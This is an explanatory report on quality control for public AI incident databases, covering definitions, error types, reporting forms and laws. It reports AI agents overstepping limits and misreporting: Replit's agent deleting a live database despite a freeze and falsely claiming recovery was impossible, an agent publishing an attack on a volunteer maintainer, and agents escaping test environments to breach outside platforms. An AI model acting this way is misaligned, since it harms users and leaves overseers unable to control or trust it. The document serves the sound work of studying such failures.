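# Quality control for crowdsourced reports of AI system failures

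## Public reports of AI failures and the errors they contain

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors, volunteers and language models build the records from news articles, court filings, social-media posts and forms submitted by the public. Much of what outsiders know about how AI systems fail comes from these databases, because developers seldom publish their internal logs.

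Legal duties to report AI failures are recent and narrow. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but those authorities have no mandate to share the reports with the public. California's law covers only a few developers and a short list of severe events, and it doesn't require public disclosure either.

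In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks through software tools) broke out of test environments and entered the networks of other companies. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of these events only from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the AI firms' own disclosures. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but Californian officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Anyone studying such failures therefore has to rely largely on public reports for now, including any mistakes they contain.

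### Reports, incidents, hazards and variants

Atherton and McGregor (2026), who edit the AI Incident Database (AIID), give its working definitions in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. A report is a source document attached to a record, and one event may have many reports. An incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system "is implicated", meaning that it played an important role in the chain of events. The definition includes "alleged" because AIID's editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on every fact. An event counts as near harm only if an outside factor prevented the damage, such as a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a fraudster with a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not count, because the safeguard worked.

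A hazard is a danger that has not yet led to a known harmful event. AIID calls this an "issue", an alleged harm or near harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". A variant is a separate incident with "the same intelligent system, substantially similar causative factors, and substantially similar harms" as one already on file. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's database, and Google's Gemini CLI, another coding tool, reportedly deleted a user's files. AIID's editors link the two records as similar, but neither is a variant of the other because the systems differ.

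The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an incident differently, as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm from a fixed list: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that an event is an incident if it causes actual harm and a hazard if the harm is only potential. The interrupted bank fraud, which AIID counts as an incident, would be a hazard under that rule.

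In practice, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) can also be broader than AIID. AIM classed as an incident a September 2026 demonstration in which researchers used AI tools to match voters in Georgia to their ballots, whereas AIID's guide presumes against including a proof of concept that nobody has exploited. AIM also logged as a hazard a television interview in which the chief executive of Anthropic warned that AI agents might take over the internet within a year. A total of "incidents and hazards" therefore includes many entries that are not events.

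### The main databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone may submit a report, and the database's *About* page invites people to submit an event when they are unsure whether it qualifies. Human editors review each submission. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database in spring 2026, and *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives a total of 6,173 reports in mid-May. The group of contributors is small. Mengesha and colleagues found 123 named contributors and an unknown number of anonymous ones. AIID's leaderboard credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, so what he reads must shape the collection a good deal.

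AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository that Charlie Pownall founded in 2019. It draws on media coverage and accepts public submissions. Because it includes controversies as well as harmful events, and automation that does not involve AI, its totals are not directly comparable with AIID's.

OECD AIM is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its articles come from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident, a hazard or neither, and the published summaries are tagged "AI generated". The OECD front page showed about 18,712 incidents and hazards at the end of October 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. The OECD is cautious about what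 such data measure, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyses them as proportions of media coverage.

In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use a language model to sort AIID's records by type of risk and severity of harm. The tracker gathers no reports of its own, so it grows as AIID grows and has the same gaps. How useful its labels are depends on how closely they match the judgement of trained human readers.

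### One record, from event to chart

Five kinds of error can enter between an event and a published statistic:

- Fabrication: a person or a program invents an event, a quotation or a detail.
- Misattribution: a record wrongly says that AI was involved, or names the wrong system, developer, user or cause.
- Duplication: two or more records describe the same event.
- Misclassification: a record carries the wrong label, for instance for the type of harm.
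- Selection bias: the failures on record differ systematically from all the failures that occur.

The Replit case passed through every stage at which these errors arise. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent part of July 2025 testing Replit's agent and posting about it. The agent deleted the live database even though Lemkin had told it to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

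Which failures become public depends first on who witnesses them. Lemkin had an audience, was already writing about the experiment, and ran the company whose data was lost. A bank employee who lost similar data might have told nobody outside the bank, in which case no database would have a record of the failure.

Much of Lemkin's evidence consisted of screenshots of the agent's own text. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes them as "what appear to be" messages from Replit. In one, the agent wrote that it had made a "catastrophic error of judgement". In another, it wrote that nobody could restore the database, which was false. Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked. Headlines treated the first message as a confession. But a language model that was wrong about whether data could be recovered is an unreliable source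 on why it deleted them, and a reporter who quotes its explanation as fact may pass on a fabrication.

Journalists introduced more errors as they retold the story. The Register reported that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data before the deletion, and that Lemkin, in a separate video, described a further error in which it created a database of 4,000 fictional people. A Cybernews headline combined the two, saying that the agent "fabricates 4,000 users, and lies to cover its tracks". The Cyber Express wrote that the agent had deleted the company's codebase, which is different from its database. These articles are also less independent than their number suggests, because they rely on the same witness. An apology from Replit's chief executive, reported in later coverage, is better corroboration than another retelling.

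AIID records sources separately from events. A submitter enters each article as a report, and an editor then creates an incident or attaches the report to an existing one. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* has five reports attached and names Atherton as editor. If each report had opened a new incident, the database would have counted one deletion five times. The boundary between incidents is not always so clear. Lemkin posted on 20 July that the agent had broken the freeze again. An editor could treat that as part of the same episode, as a variant or as a new incident, and the choice affects the incident count.

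Atherton's description is cautious, using "reportedly" three times in three sentences. The fields that identify the parties involved are less reliable. They list "Replit AI agent" among the developers and deployers, although it is the product, and Atherton and McGregor now tell editors to move products out of those fields. SaaStr is listed only as a harmed party, although the guide defines deployers to include anyone who intentionally used the system. These problems are minor, but they affect any count of incidents by deployer.

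The record's risk labels come from an MIT taxonomy and are marked "Machine-Classified". They place the event under "Lack of capability or robustness" and describe it as unintentional. That is defensible, but someone who gave more weight to the disregarded instruction and the false statements might choose another category, and a chart of failure types based on these labels would then change.

AIM has its own entry for the event, so a researcher who merges the two databases must match the entries to avoid counting the deletion twice. The machine-written text in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) also describes the agent as fabricating data to cover up the deletion and refers to "permanent data loss". The Register's sequence of events contradicts the cover-up claim, and Lemkin's post about the successful rollback contradicts the claim of permanent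 loss.

Finally, the record is counted in an annual chart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, shows 362 AIID incidents for 2025 against 233 for 2024, and Incident 1152 is presumably one of the 362. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republished the previous edition's series with a note that AIID tracks "cases of ethical misuse of AI", which hardly fits a coding agent that malfunctioned. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* says the latest rise reflects AI's broader presence in the world. That may well be part of the explanation, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes how readily people report failures, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. The chart alone cannot separate these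 factors. The total is also not final, because editors keep adding incidents to past years.

A second record shows that press reports of AI failures can contain fabrications. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Ars Technica covered the story and withdrew its article less than two hours later. Ars Technica's *Retraction* (2026) explains only that the piece "did not meet our standards". AIID lists the article as a separate incident and reports that it presented purportedly AI-generated text as direct quotations from Shambaugh. An editor who had copied those quotations in good faith would have filed them as evidence.

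Attribution in this case also rests on thin evidence. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that crustacean emoji on the agent's profile pointed to OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and concluded that the agent seemed to run on it. This inference is reasonable and may be correct, but it does not identify which company's model wrote the post. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists OpenClaw among the alleged developers and the underlying language model as unknown. Its description also lists the operator as unidentified, although the last attached report is titled "The Operator Came Forward". The operator may have stayed anonymous, but someone who read only the description would not learn that anyone had come forward.

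These errors appeared in other fields long before they appeared in AI databases. Wikipedia's volunteers have had to decide which sources to trust and how to correct articles publicly. In citizen science, amateurs record observations, such as sightings of birds and plants, and researchers must allow for misidentifications and for places where nobody looked. Medicine-safety agencies collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. Many of these reports are incomplete or duplicated, and the agencies usually do not know how many people took the drug.

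### Learning from cases and counting them

People use incident records for two purposes, which require different qualities. One is to learn from a single case. An engineer who reads about Replit can learn that test and live databases need to be separate, that instructions to an agent are no substitute for a technical lock, and that a rollback is worth trying even when the agent has ruled it out. One well-documented event is enough for this, even if it was unusual, but the details have to be right. AIM reported "permanent data loss" instead of the successful rollback, so an engineer relying on its account would miss the third lesson.

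The other purpose is to count failures and learn whether they are becoming more common or which kind is most frequent. A wrong detail may not matter for this as long as each event has one record and the label being studied is correct. Counting requires known coverage, meaning some idea of what share of all such events reaches the database and whether that share is changing. Turning a count into a rate also requires a denominator, the amount of use over which the failures occurred. The Replit record is detailed but provides neither coverage nor a denominator. A brief crash report in a road-safety regulator's records might teach an engineer almost nothing but still be excellent for counting if the law required every operator to file one.

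Some records are of little use either for learning from cases or for counting them. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an AIM entry based on a news story about statistics on more than 300 cases in July 2026 in which AI systems reportedly escaped control, lied or ignored instructions. The entry has too little detail to learn from, and it adds only one to a count, although the story concerned hundreds of cases. Two AIM entries of 12 September 2026 appear to concern the same announcement by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about slowing AI development. If so, the duplicate does a reader no harm but inflates the total by one.

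Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present AIID's counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator and a clear account of coverage bias. How editors spend their time also depends on whether they want to improve individual cases or the count. Reading the primary documents behind one record improves it as a case, but an hour spent searching the local press of a country that AIID barely covers does more to improve the count.

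## Collecting and screening reports

An editor can improve a record only as far as the submitted material allows. If the person reporting a failure didn't note which model they were using, nobody may be able to find out a year later. The questions on the form, the promises made to submitters and the rules for rejecting submissions therefore shape a database before editing begins.

### What a usable report contains

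Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared the forms on which people report AI flaws and distinguished nearly thirty kinds of information that a form might collect. For a public incident database, six things matter most:

- System and version: a product name is seldom enough. Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products. Without these details a developer may be unable to reproduce the fault, and an editor may blame the model for an error in the product built around it.
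- Date: this means the day of the event, which may be months before the article about it. Developers need it to find the session in their logs. Without it, an editor has trouble telling one event from two. Companies also change hosted models without users noticing, so a fault that nobody can reproduce in June may have been real in March.
- Prompt and output: an alarming sentence means little if the user told the model to write it, so a reviewer needs the whole exchange, including any earlier instructions. The number of attempts matters too, because the same prompt can produce different answers. One bad answer in two tries is a different finding from one in a thousand.
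- Harm: who suffered it, what it was, and whether it has happened yet. If this is missing, nobody can separate an incident from a hazard.
- Evidence: logs, files, court documents or links that someone else can check. A reviewer can neither confirm nor dismiss an allegation that comes with none.
- The reporter's relation to the event: the reporter may be a victim, a user, an employee, a researcher who provoked the failure on purpose, or someone who read about it. An editor who doesn't know may take five readers of one article for five witnesses.

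A form can only collect what the person submitting it knows. Jason Lemkin, whose database Replit's agent deleted, could have supplied all six. Someone who submits a news article about the deletion can usually supply only a link, a date and whatever details the journalist included. Because AIID consists largely of material already in the news, adding a compulsory box for the prompt would mostly produce blanks and guesses, and emailing Lemkin would have been more useful.

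### Twelve channels and one shared form

The twelve channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed include four forms run by AI developers (one each for Anthropic and Google, two for OpenAI), three run by security organisations, and those of AIID and AIAAIC. The shortest form has 7 fields and the longest, from the research organisation MITRE, has 53. AIID requires reporters to fill in 7 of its 19 fields, and AIAAIC requires 9 of 10. Most of the twelve forms either collect only the model's name or leave the reporter to put further details about the model in a free-text box.

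The rules on which reports qualify also differ. Each of the four developer forms accepts only reports about that developer's own systems, and three cover only security vulnerabilities. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, three of which qualify for its vulnerability programme. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Some researchers posted their discoveries on social media instead.

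A person who finds the right form may still have to fill in several more, because the same attack often works on models from several companies and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Security organisations and developers want to know whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, because that determines how quickly they must act. Only two of the twelve forms collect this information, and only three allow the reporter to stay anonymous.

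If an image generator produces sexual material involving a child, a reporter who possesses or submits it as evidence may commit a crime. Of the twelve forms, only AIID's gave guidance on this.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. People who file reports wanted a short form, while people who receive them wanted more detail. As a compromise, the form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers sort the report into one of four types (real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard) and determine which questions appear next. If the third answer is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

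FLARE-AI requires reporters to fill in six fields and lets them fill in up to 30. It then produces a machine-readable file, which the reporter can download without sharing or send in one step to a selection of developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI keeps no copy unless the reporter chooses to send one. Each file has an identifier, which should help recipients notice when they hold the same report.

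There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws that they had found earlier, and their complaints led to clearer terms and a new "unknown" option. That option matters because people who cannot answer "unknown" tend to guess, and users of the database cannot tell those guesses from knowledge. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system brings in more reports or speeds up their handling. The system also does not check whether reports are true, so a careless report can go to a dozen organisations at once, and each has to discover its flaws separately.

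### Whom to ask and what to promise

Designing a reporting system involves more than wording the form. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and healthcare, and described each system by seven design choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
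| Goal | Learning about safety; holding someone accountable |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss, harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; required by law |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

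A reporting system's goal constrains most of its other design choices. A pilot or an engineer will not volunteer a mistake to an agency that might fine them for it, so voluntary reports to a system designed to punish seldom provide much information. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursued both learning and accountability, and suggest building separate ones. They classify the independent AI databases as learning systems, and doubt that these can do much for accountability beyond making the public aware of harm.

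Collecting reports from more kinds of people brings in more events and adds detail to known ones. Wei and Heim cite research estimating that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff were the source of 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that were already on file. An AI database that rejected second reports of a known incident would lose that kind of detail.

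AI failure databases also have little direct contact with the people who see failures. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If AI users behave similarly, most complaints will go to the company whose chatbot or app they were using, and the failure will reach an independent database only if someone tells the press.

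A reporting threshold can be set too high or too low. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A system restricted to serious injury would have missed nearly everything the hospital could learn from. A low threshold may overwhelm reviewers with complaints about products that are only annoying. Vague or badly drawn thresholds are worse than either, because they make it easier to avoid reporting. Some American states used to exempt encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

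Reports can be anonymous, meaning only the reporter knows who wrote them, or confidential, meaning the recipient also knows but keeps it secret. Anonymity reassures people who fear for their jobs, though Wei and Heim note that fear of exposure persists. Anonymity also makes follow-up difficult or impossible, which is a serious drawback because the first version of a report is usually incomplete.

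### California's public channel

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) created a reporting channel open to the public. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state agency that coordinates disaster response, links to a reporting portal from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Both the public and developers can use the portal to file reports confidentially.

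The channel accepts only "critical safety incidents", and according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these take four forms:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
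- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

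An ordinary user would struggle to meet this standard. Most people who see an AI system fail do not know how much computing went into training it, and the deception clause concerns events inside a developer's own systems that outsiders rarely witness. The law requires the Cal OES form to cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A member of the public must therefore make a legal argument that the event meets the threshold. The law does not require fields for the model and its version, the prompt, supporting evidence or the reporter's relation to the event.

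According to AGORA's text, Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. From January 2027 it must produce a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which would leave out any public report that nobody at the agency opened. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that the versions shared with legislators and the governor may omit details that companies call trade secrets. Cal OES's page gives no count of reports received, so the summary due in 2027 should provide the first official figures.

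The Hugging Face breach, which fell below this threshold, led to calls to change the law. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November the governor's office published recommendations to expand incident reporting. The press release announcing them, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

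Widening the definition would bring more of these events to the state, but someone would have to sort the reports. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and twelve co-authors list the triage of incident information among the choices California makes in implementing the law. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws with incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, so they face similar decisions.

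### Automatic filters and volunteer reviewers

eBird, a database of bird sightings run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, has solved part of the problem of sorting far more reports than experts could read. For each region, it has a filter that sets the highest number of each species an observer would normally see at that time of year. Most entries fall under the limit and go straight into the database. If someone enters 40 of a bird usually seen in twos and threes, or a species that should be on another continent that month, the software asks them to confirm the entry and add details.

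The flagged entry then goes to a volunteer who knows the birds of that region. The reviewer looks at the description and at any photograph or sound recording, and may write to the observer with questions. If the reviewer is not convinced, the sighting stays on the observer's personal list but does not appear in the public maps or in the data that scientists use. The observer keeps the record, and a reviewer can accept it later if better evidence turns up. (eBird also encourages complete checklists of every species that an observer identified, which matter for estimating how common birds are.)

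The filter does not catch plausible mistakes, such as when someone confuses one common sparrow with another and reports a believable number in a believable month. eBird's procedure concentrates scarce expertise on unlikely reports and lets through some errors in plausible ones.

eBird's approach is harder to apply to AI failures. eBird bases its limits on generations of knowledge about where birds live, and those ranges shift slowly. Nobody has comparable data on how often coding agents delete databases, and any data from 2025 would describe models that few people still use. An unusual report may also be the most valuable one. In February 2026, a filter based on past incidents would have flagged a report that an AI agent had published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and a busy reviewer might have dismissed it as a joke.

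Simpler checks would work for AI incident reports. Software can flag a report that names a model which did not exist on the date of the event, pairs a product with the wrong company, or alleges a death without linking to any source. A person should review each flagged report, and the software should never reject one automatically, because the reporter may have made a mistake about a real event. Reviewers with regional or specialist knowledge would also help. A reader of Portuguese who knows Brazilian newspapers can judge a report from São Paulo much better than an English-speaking editor with a translation tool, and a specialist in medical software can better judge reports of hospital incidents. AIID's 123 named contributors are too few to cover many regions and specialisms yet, but it could start with the languages in which it receives most reports.

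eBird's treatment of doubtful records is perhaps the easiest part to copy. A database can keep an unconfirmed report out of its public counts without deleting it, so that a second witness who comes forward months later has something to corroborate.

### Confidentiality and call-backs in aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles a different problem, which is that the people who know most about a near miss are often those who caused it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which runs the system for the FAA. NASA does not regulate airlines and cannot punish anyone, and Wei and Heim consider this separation one reason people trust the system. They say ASRS has received more than 2 million reports since it began in 1975.

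The reporter gives a name and contact details on a detachable strip. Analysts with aviation experience read the account, look for hazards that need an urgent warning, and may phone the reporter to ask about anything missing from it. NASA then returns the strip to the reporter with a date stamp and removes identifying details from the report before adding it to the database. Reports are therefore confidential while analysts may still have questions, and anonymous afterwards.

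The date stamp can help protect a pilot from punishment. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will generally not impose a fine or suspend their licence, provided that the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, the pilot filed the report within ten days, and the FAA had found no violation by them in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. This limited immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to report but still lets the FAA punish deliberate recklessness.

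Most of this would be hard to reproduce for AI. The FAA can offer immunity because it can revoke a pilot's licence. Engineers at AI companies have no such licence to lose. They are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit, and a non-profit database cannot promise to prevent either. Companies also have legal reasons to stay silent. Wei and Heim add that aviation's voluntary programmes draw on trade unions, which hardly exist in AI, and that competition makes developers reluctant to share technical information.

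The American railway industry, which is similar to aviation, copied ASRS with NASA again in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought the system ineffective. A trusted recipient does not seem to be enough if companies see no benefit in joining.

ASRS removes the names of airlines as well as pilots, since a mechanic can learn from a faulty procedure without knowing whose it was. Doing the same in public AI databases would conflict with part of their purpose, which is to record which company's system did what. Without company names, they would lose much of their value to journalists, regulators and customers.

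Call-backs, however, don't require a law or immunity. If a database collects email addresses in confidence, its editors can ask witnesses for the model version, the full log and the date, which are often missing from forms. AIID allows anonymous submission and should probably keep doing so, but it could note on the form that anonymous reports are harder to confirm. Call-backs take time. NASA's analysts are paid specialists, but an editor who already handles hundreds of incidents could not call every submitter and would have to reserve calls for first-hand reports of serious or novel failures.

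### Flooding and incentives

Rewards can bring in reports that nobody would otherwise write, but they also attract many unwanted ones. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, offered a "misalignment bounty" for clear and reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing goals that were unsafe or that their users had not intended. It received 295 submissions and gave awards to nine, or about 3%. If each submission took half an hour to read, reading them all would take almost 150 hours, or more than 16 hours per award.

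The other 286 submissions were not necessarily false. A submission could describe a genuine failure and still lose because it was unclear, hard to reproduce or less interesting than others. Contestants set out to make agents misbehave, so an editor who filed all nine winners as incidents would be counting staged events alongside accidents. A reproducible demonstration shows that a system can fail in a certain way, which in incident databases' terms is usually evidence of a hazard.

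A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2019 the project began paying for reports of security vulnerabilities, and over the life of the scheme it confirmed 87 and paid out more than $100,000. Then people began to submit reports written by language models. These were long, polite and technically worded, and often described faults that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, said that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. He stopped the payments at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched claims.

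The harm came from an imbalance in effort. Someone could generate a report in minutes and lose nothing if it was wrong, while a volunteer might spend hours finding out that the flaw didn't exist. But banning AI-written reports would have been the wrong remedy. In autumn 2025, security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to search curl's code and sent the project a list of possible defects, which led to about 50 fixes. By November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors described it as documented fact that AI models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Reviewers need to know whether somebody checked the claim before sending it.

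Incident databases pay nothing for reports, so they attract fewer people looking for quick money than curl does. But a submitter may want to embarrass a competitor, promote a security product or climb a contributors' leaderboard, and a language model makes each of these easier. Incidents are also harder to verify than software flaws. A curl developer can run the code to see whether it crashes, but a database editor cannot rerun a conversation with a model that the company has since withdrawn. A fabricated incident with a convincing screenshot could therefore take longer to refute than a fabricated vulnerability. Transcripts posted online are hard to verify for the same reason.

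Stricter submission requirements would save reviewers a good deal of work, but they would also exclude people who have been harmed and have no documents. A form that required a version number, a full log and a reproduction of the failure would have stopped much of what curl received. However, a tenant whose application a screening algorithm rejected may never learn the program's name, let alone its version. Security researchers could complete the same form easily, so the database would mostly contain failures that experts provoke rather than those that harm ordinary people.

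For these reasons, it makes more sense for a database to accept reports freely and be strict about which ones it publishes as incidents. A short form with an "unknown" option lets the tenant report. Automatic checks can then sort submissions by which ones a person should read first, and a reviewer can ask for evidence before counting the report towards any total. It is fair to require proof of reproduction from someone who claims to have found a flaw in a model, since they can run the test again, but not from someone describing what happened to them once.

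This arrangement still needs reviewers, and if submissions grow faster than the number of reviewers, a backlog will form and editors will have to reject more reports without a full review. Editors who tighten their rules should publish the date of the change and the number of submissions they reject. Otherwise, readers may mistake a drop in the annual count for a drop in AI failures.

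## Establishing that an AI system was involved, and which one

An editor who decides to publish a report still has to judge separately whether the event happened, whether AI was involved, which system and version it was, and whether that system caused the harm. Good evidence on one of these questions may be useless on another. For example, a court opinion can prove that a lawyer cited cases that don't exist, even if it contains nothing about where the lawyer got them.

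| Question | Evidence that usually settles it | Evidence that only suggests an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event happen? | Court records, official investigations, server logs, or an admission by someone with a reason to deny it | A screenshot, or many articles that rely on one witness |
| Was AI involved? | An admission by the user or operator, account records, or logs of the tool's output | The style of a text, invented citations, or the score from an AI-detection program |
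| Which system and version? | The developer's logs, or a saved request that includes the model's identifier | The name an agent gives itself, the cloud service it runs on, or a developer's market share |
| Did the system cause the harm? | Full logs, ideally with a rerun in which the suspected cause is absent | Harm that followed soon after the output, or the system's own explanation |

A brand name does not identify the version of a system. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a product named in 2022 is technically identical to the product with the same name in 2026. A record can still be sound without a version. If witnesses see a robotaxi hit a parked car, nobody needs the software's release number to know that an automated driving system was involved.

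### AIID's inclusion test and wording rules

AIID's editors apply a five-question test before they create an incident:

- Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events? A trend or a general risk is not enough.
- Can the editor identify an AI system? It need not be a particular model, but a source has to establish that AI of some kind was involved.
- Did the AI help produce the harm? It doesn't count if a company in the story merely develops AI, or collected the data in order to train it.
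- Was there harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Is the evidence adequate? At least one source must support the essential event, and the editor must be able to express any uncertainty without speculating.

To judge the AI's role, editors ask a but-for question: without the system, "would this specific harm probably have occurred in substantially the same way?" If a company gathers employees' data for an AI project and exposes it through badly set access permissions, AIID leaves the incident out, because data for a payroll project would have leaked the same way. AIID does include cases where a chatbot invents a precedent and a lawyer files it in court, since the false citation would probably not exist without the chatbot.

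The but-for question is harder to answer when AI replaces a person who might have made the same mistake. For example, an employer's screening program may reject an applicant whom the previous recruiter would have rejected for the same bad reason. Careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether to include this case. A strict reading of the question would exclude it, but the guide also lists "the automation of a consequential decision" among the ways AI can be implicated, and an editor could argue that rejection by software is not "substantially the same" as rejection by a recruiter.

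A yes to the but-for question doesn't mean that the AI malfunctioned. In a voice-cloning fraud, the cloning program may have worked as its developer intended. The guide offers misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways to analyse incidents, and anyone counting malfunctions needs to distinguish them from other incidents before using the total.

For the main source of a new record, editors prefer a primary public document, such as a court filing, an official investigation or a company's disclosure. Next comes an independent report with clear sourcing, then a specialised or local report with facts unavailable elsewhere. A first-hand social-media post is the last resort, used when it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it. Under the guide, editors avoid screenshots that nobody can trace to their origin. Among sources of similar quality, they choose the earliest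 one without a paywall.

This ranking is sensible, but no single order can suit all four questions. A company's disclosure may be the best available source on which model was running and the worst on who was to blame. Atherton and McGregor note that primary sources can be authoritative about what an institution did and still be self-protective about responsibility, and recommend combining such sources with independent journalism.

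The wording of a claim in a record depends on who has confirmed it. Editors write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit or an unconfirmed article. If a company admits an event, editors state the event directly but stay cautious about any harm or causation the company disputes. They can state a court's or regulator's formal finding as fact, but they still call wrongdoing "alleged" after a settlement without an admission. If someone disputes whether a video is AI-generated, the record should name whoever made the determination. A detection program's output may not be enough to state as fact that the video is AI-generated.

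The word "reportedly" doesn't show which part of a claim is in doubt. "A chatbot reportedly gave a patient dangerous advice" could mean that the advice is unconfirmed, or that the advice is certain and the chatbot's role is not. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, was more precise in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation stated plainly that it had found unapproved edits by AI agents. It wrote that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, and that their traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. This wording shows that the foundation was sure of the edits, fairly confident about the operator and unsure whether the traffic contributed to the outage.

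AIID's guide bars editors from guessing the developer, including from a law firm's client list, the visual style of an output or general market prevalence. If editors attributed every unnamed chatbot to the market leader, a chart of incidents by developer would partly reflect market share, and readers would mistake it for a safety record. When a source establishes the kind of technology but not who made it, editors can enter a class such as "generative AI developers", but they name nobody if even the role is uncertain.

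Separate fields for developer, deployer and implicated system let a database record an incident without accusing a company when there is no evidence of who built the system. When a lawyer files a brief with citations that an undisclosed chatbot invented, the record lists the lawyer as deployer and an "AI-assisted legal drafting" tool as the system, and names no company as developer. Someone studying legal errors can still use the record.

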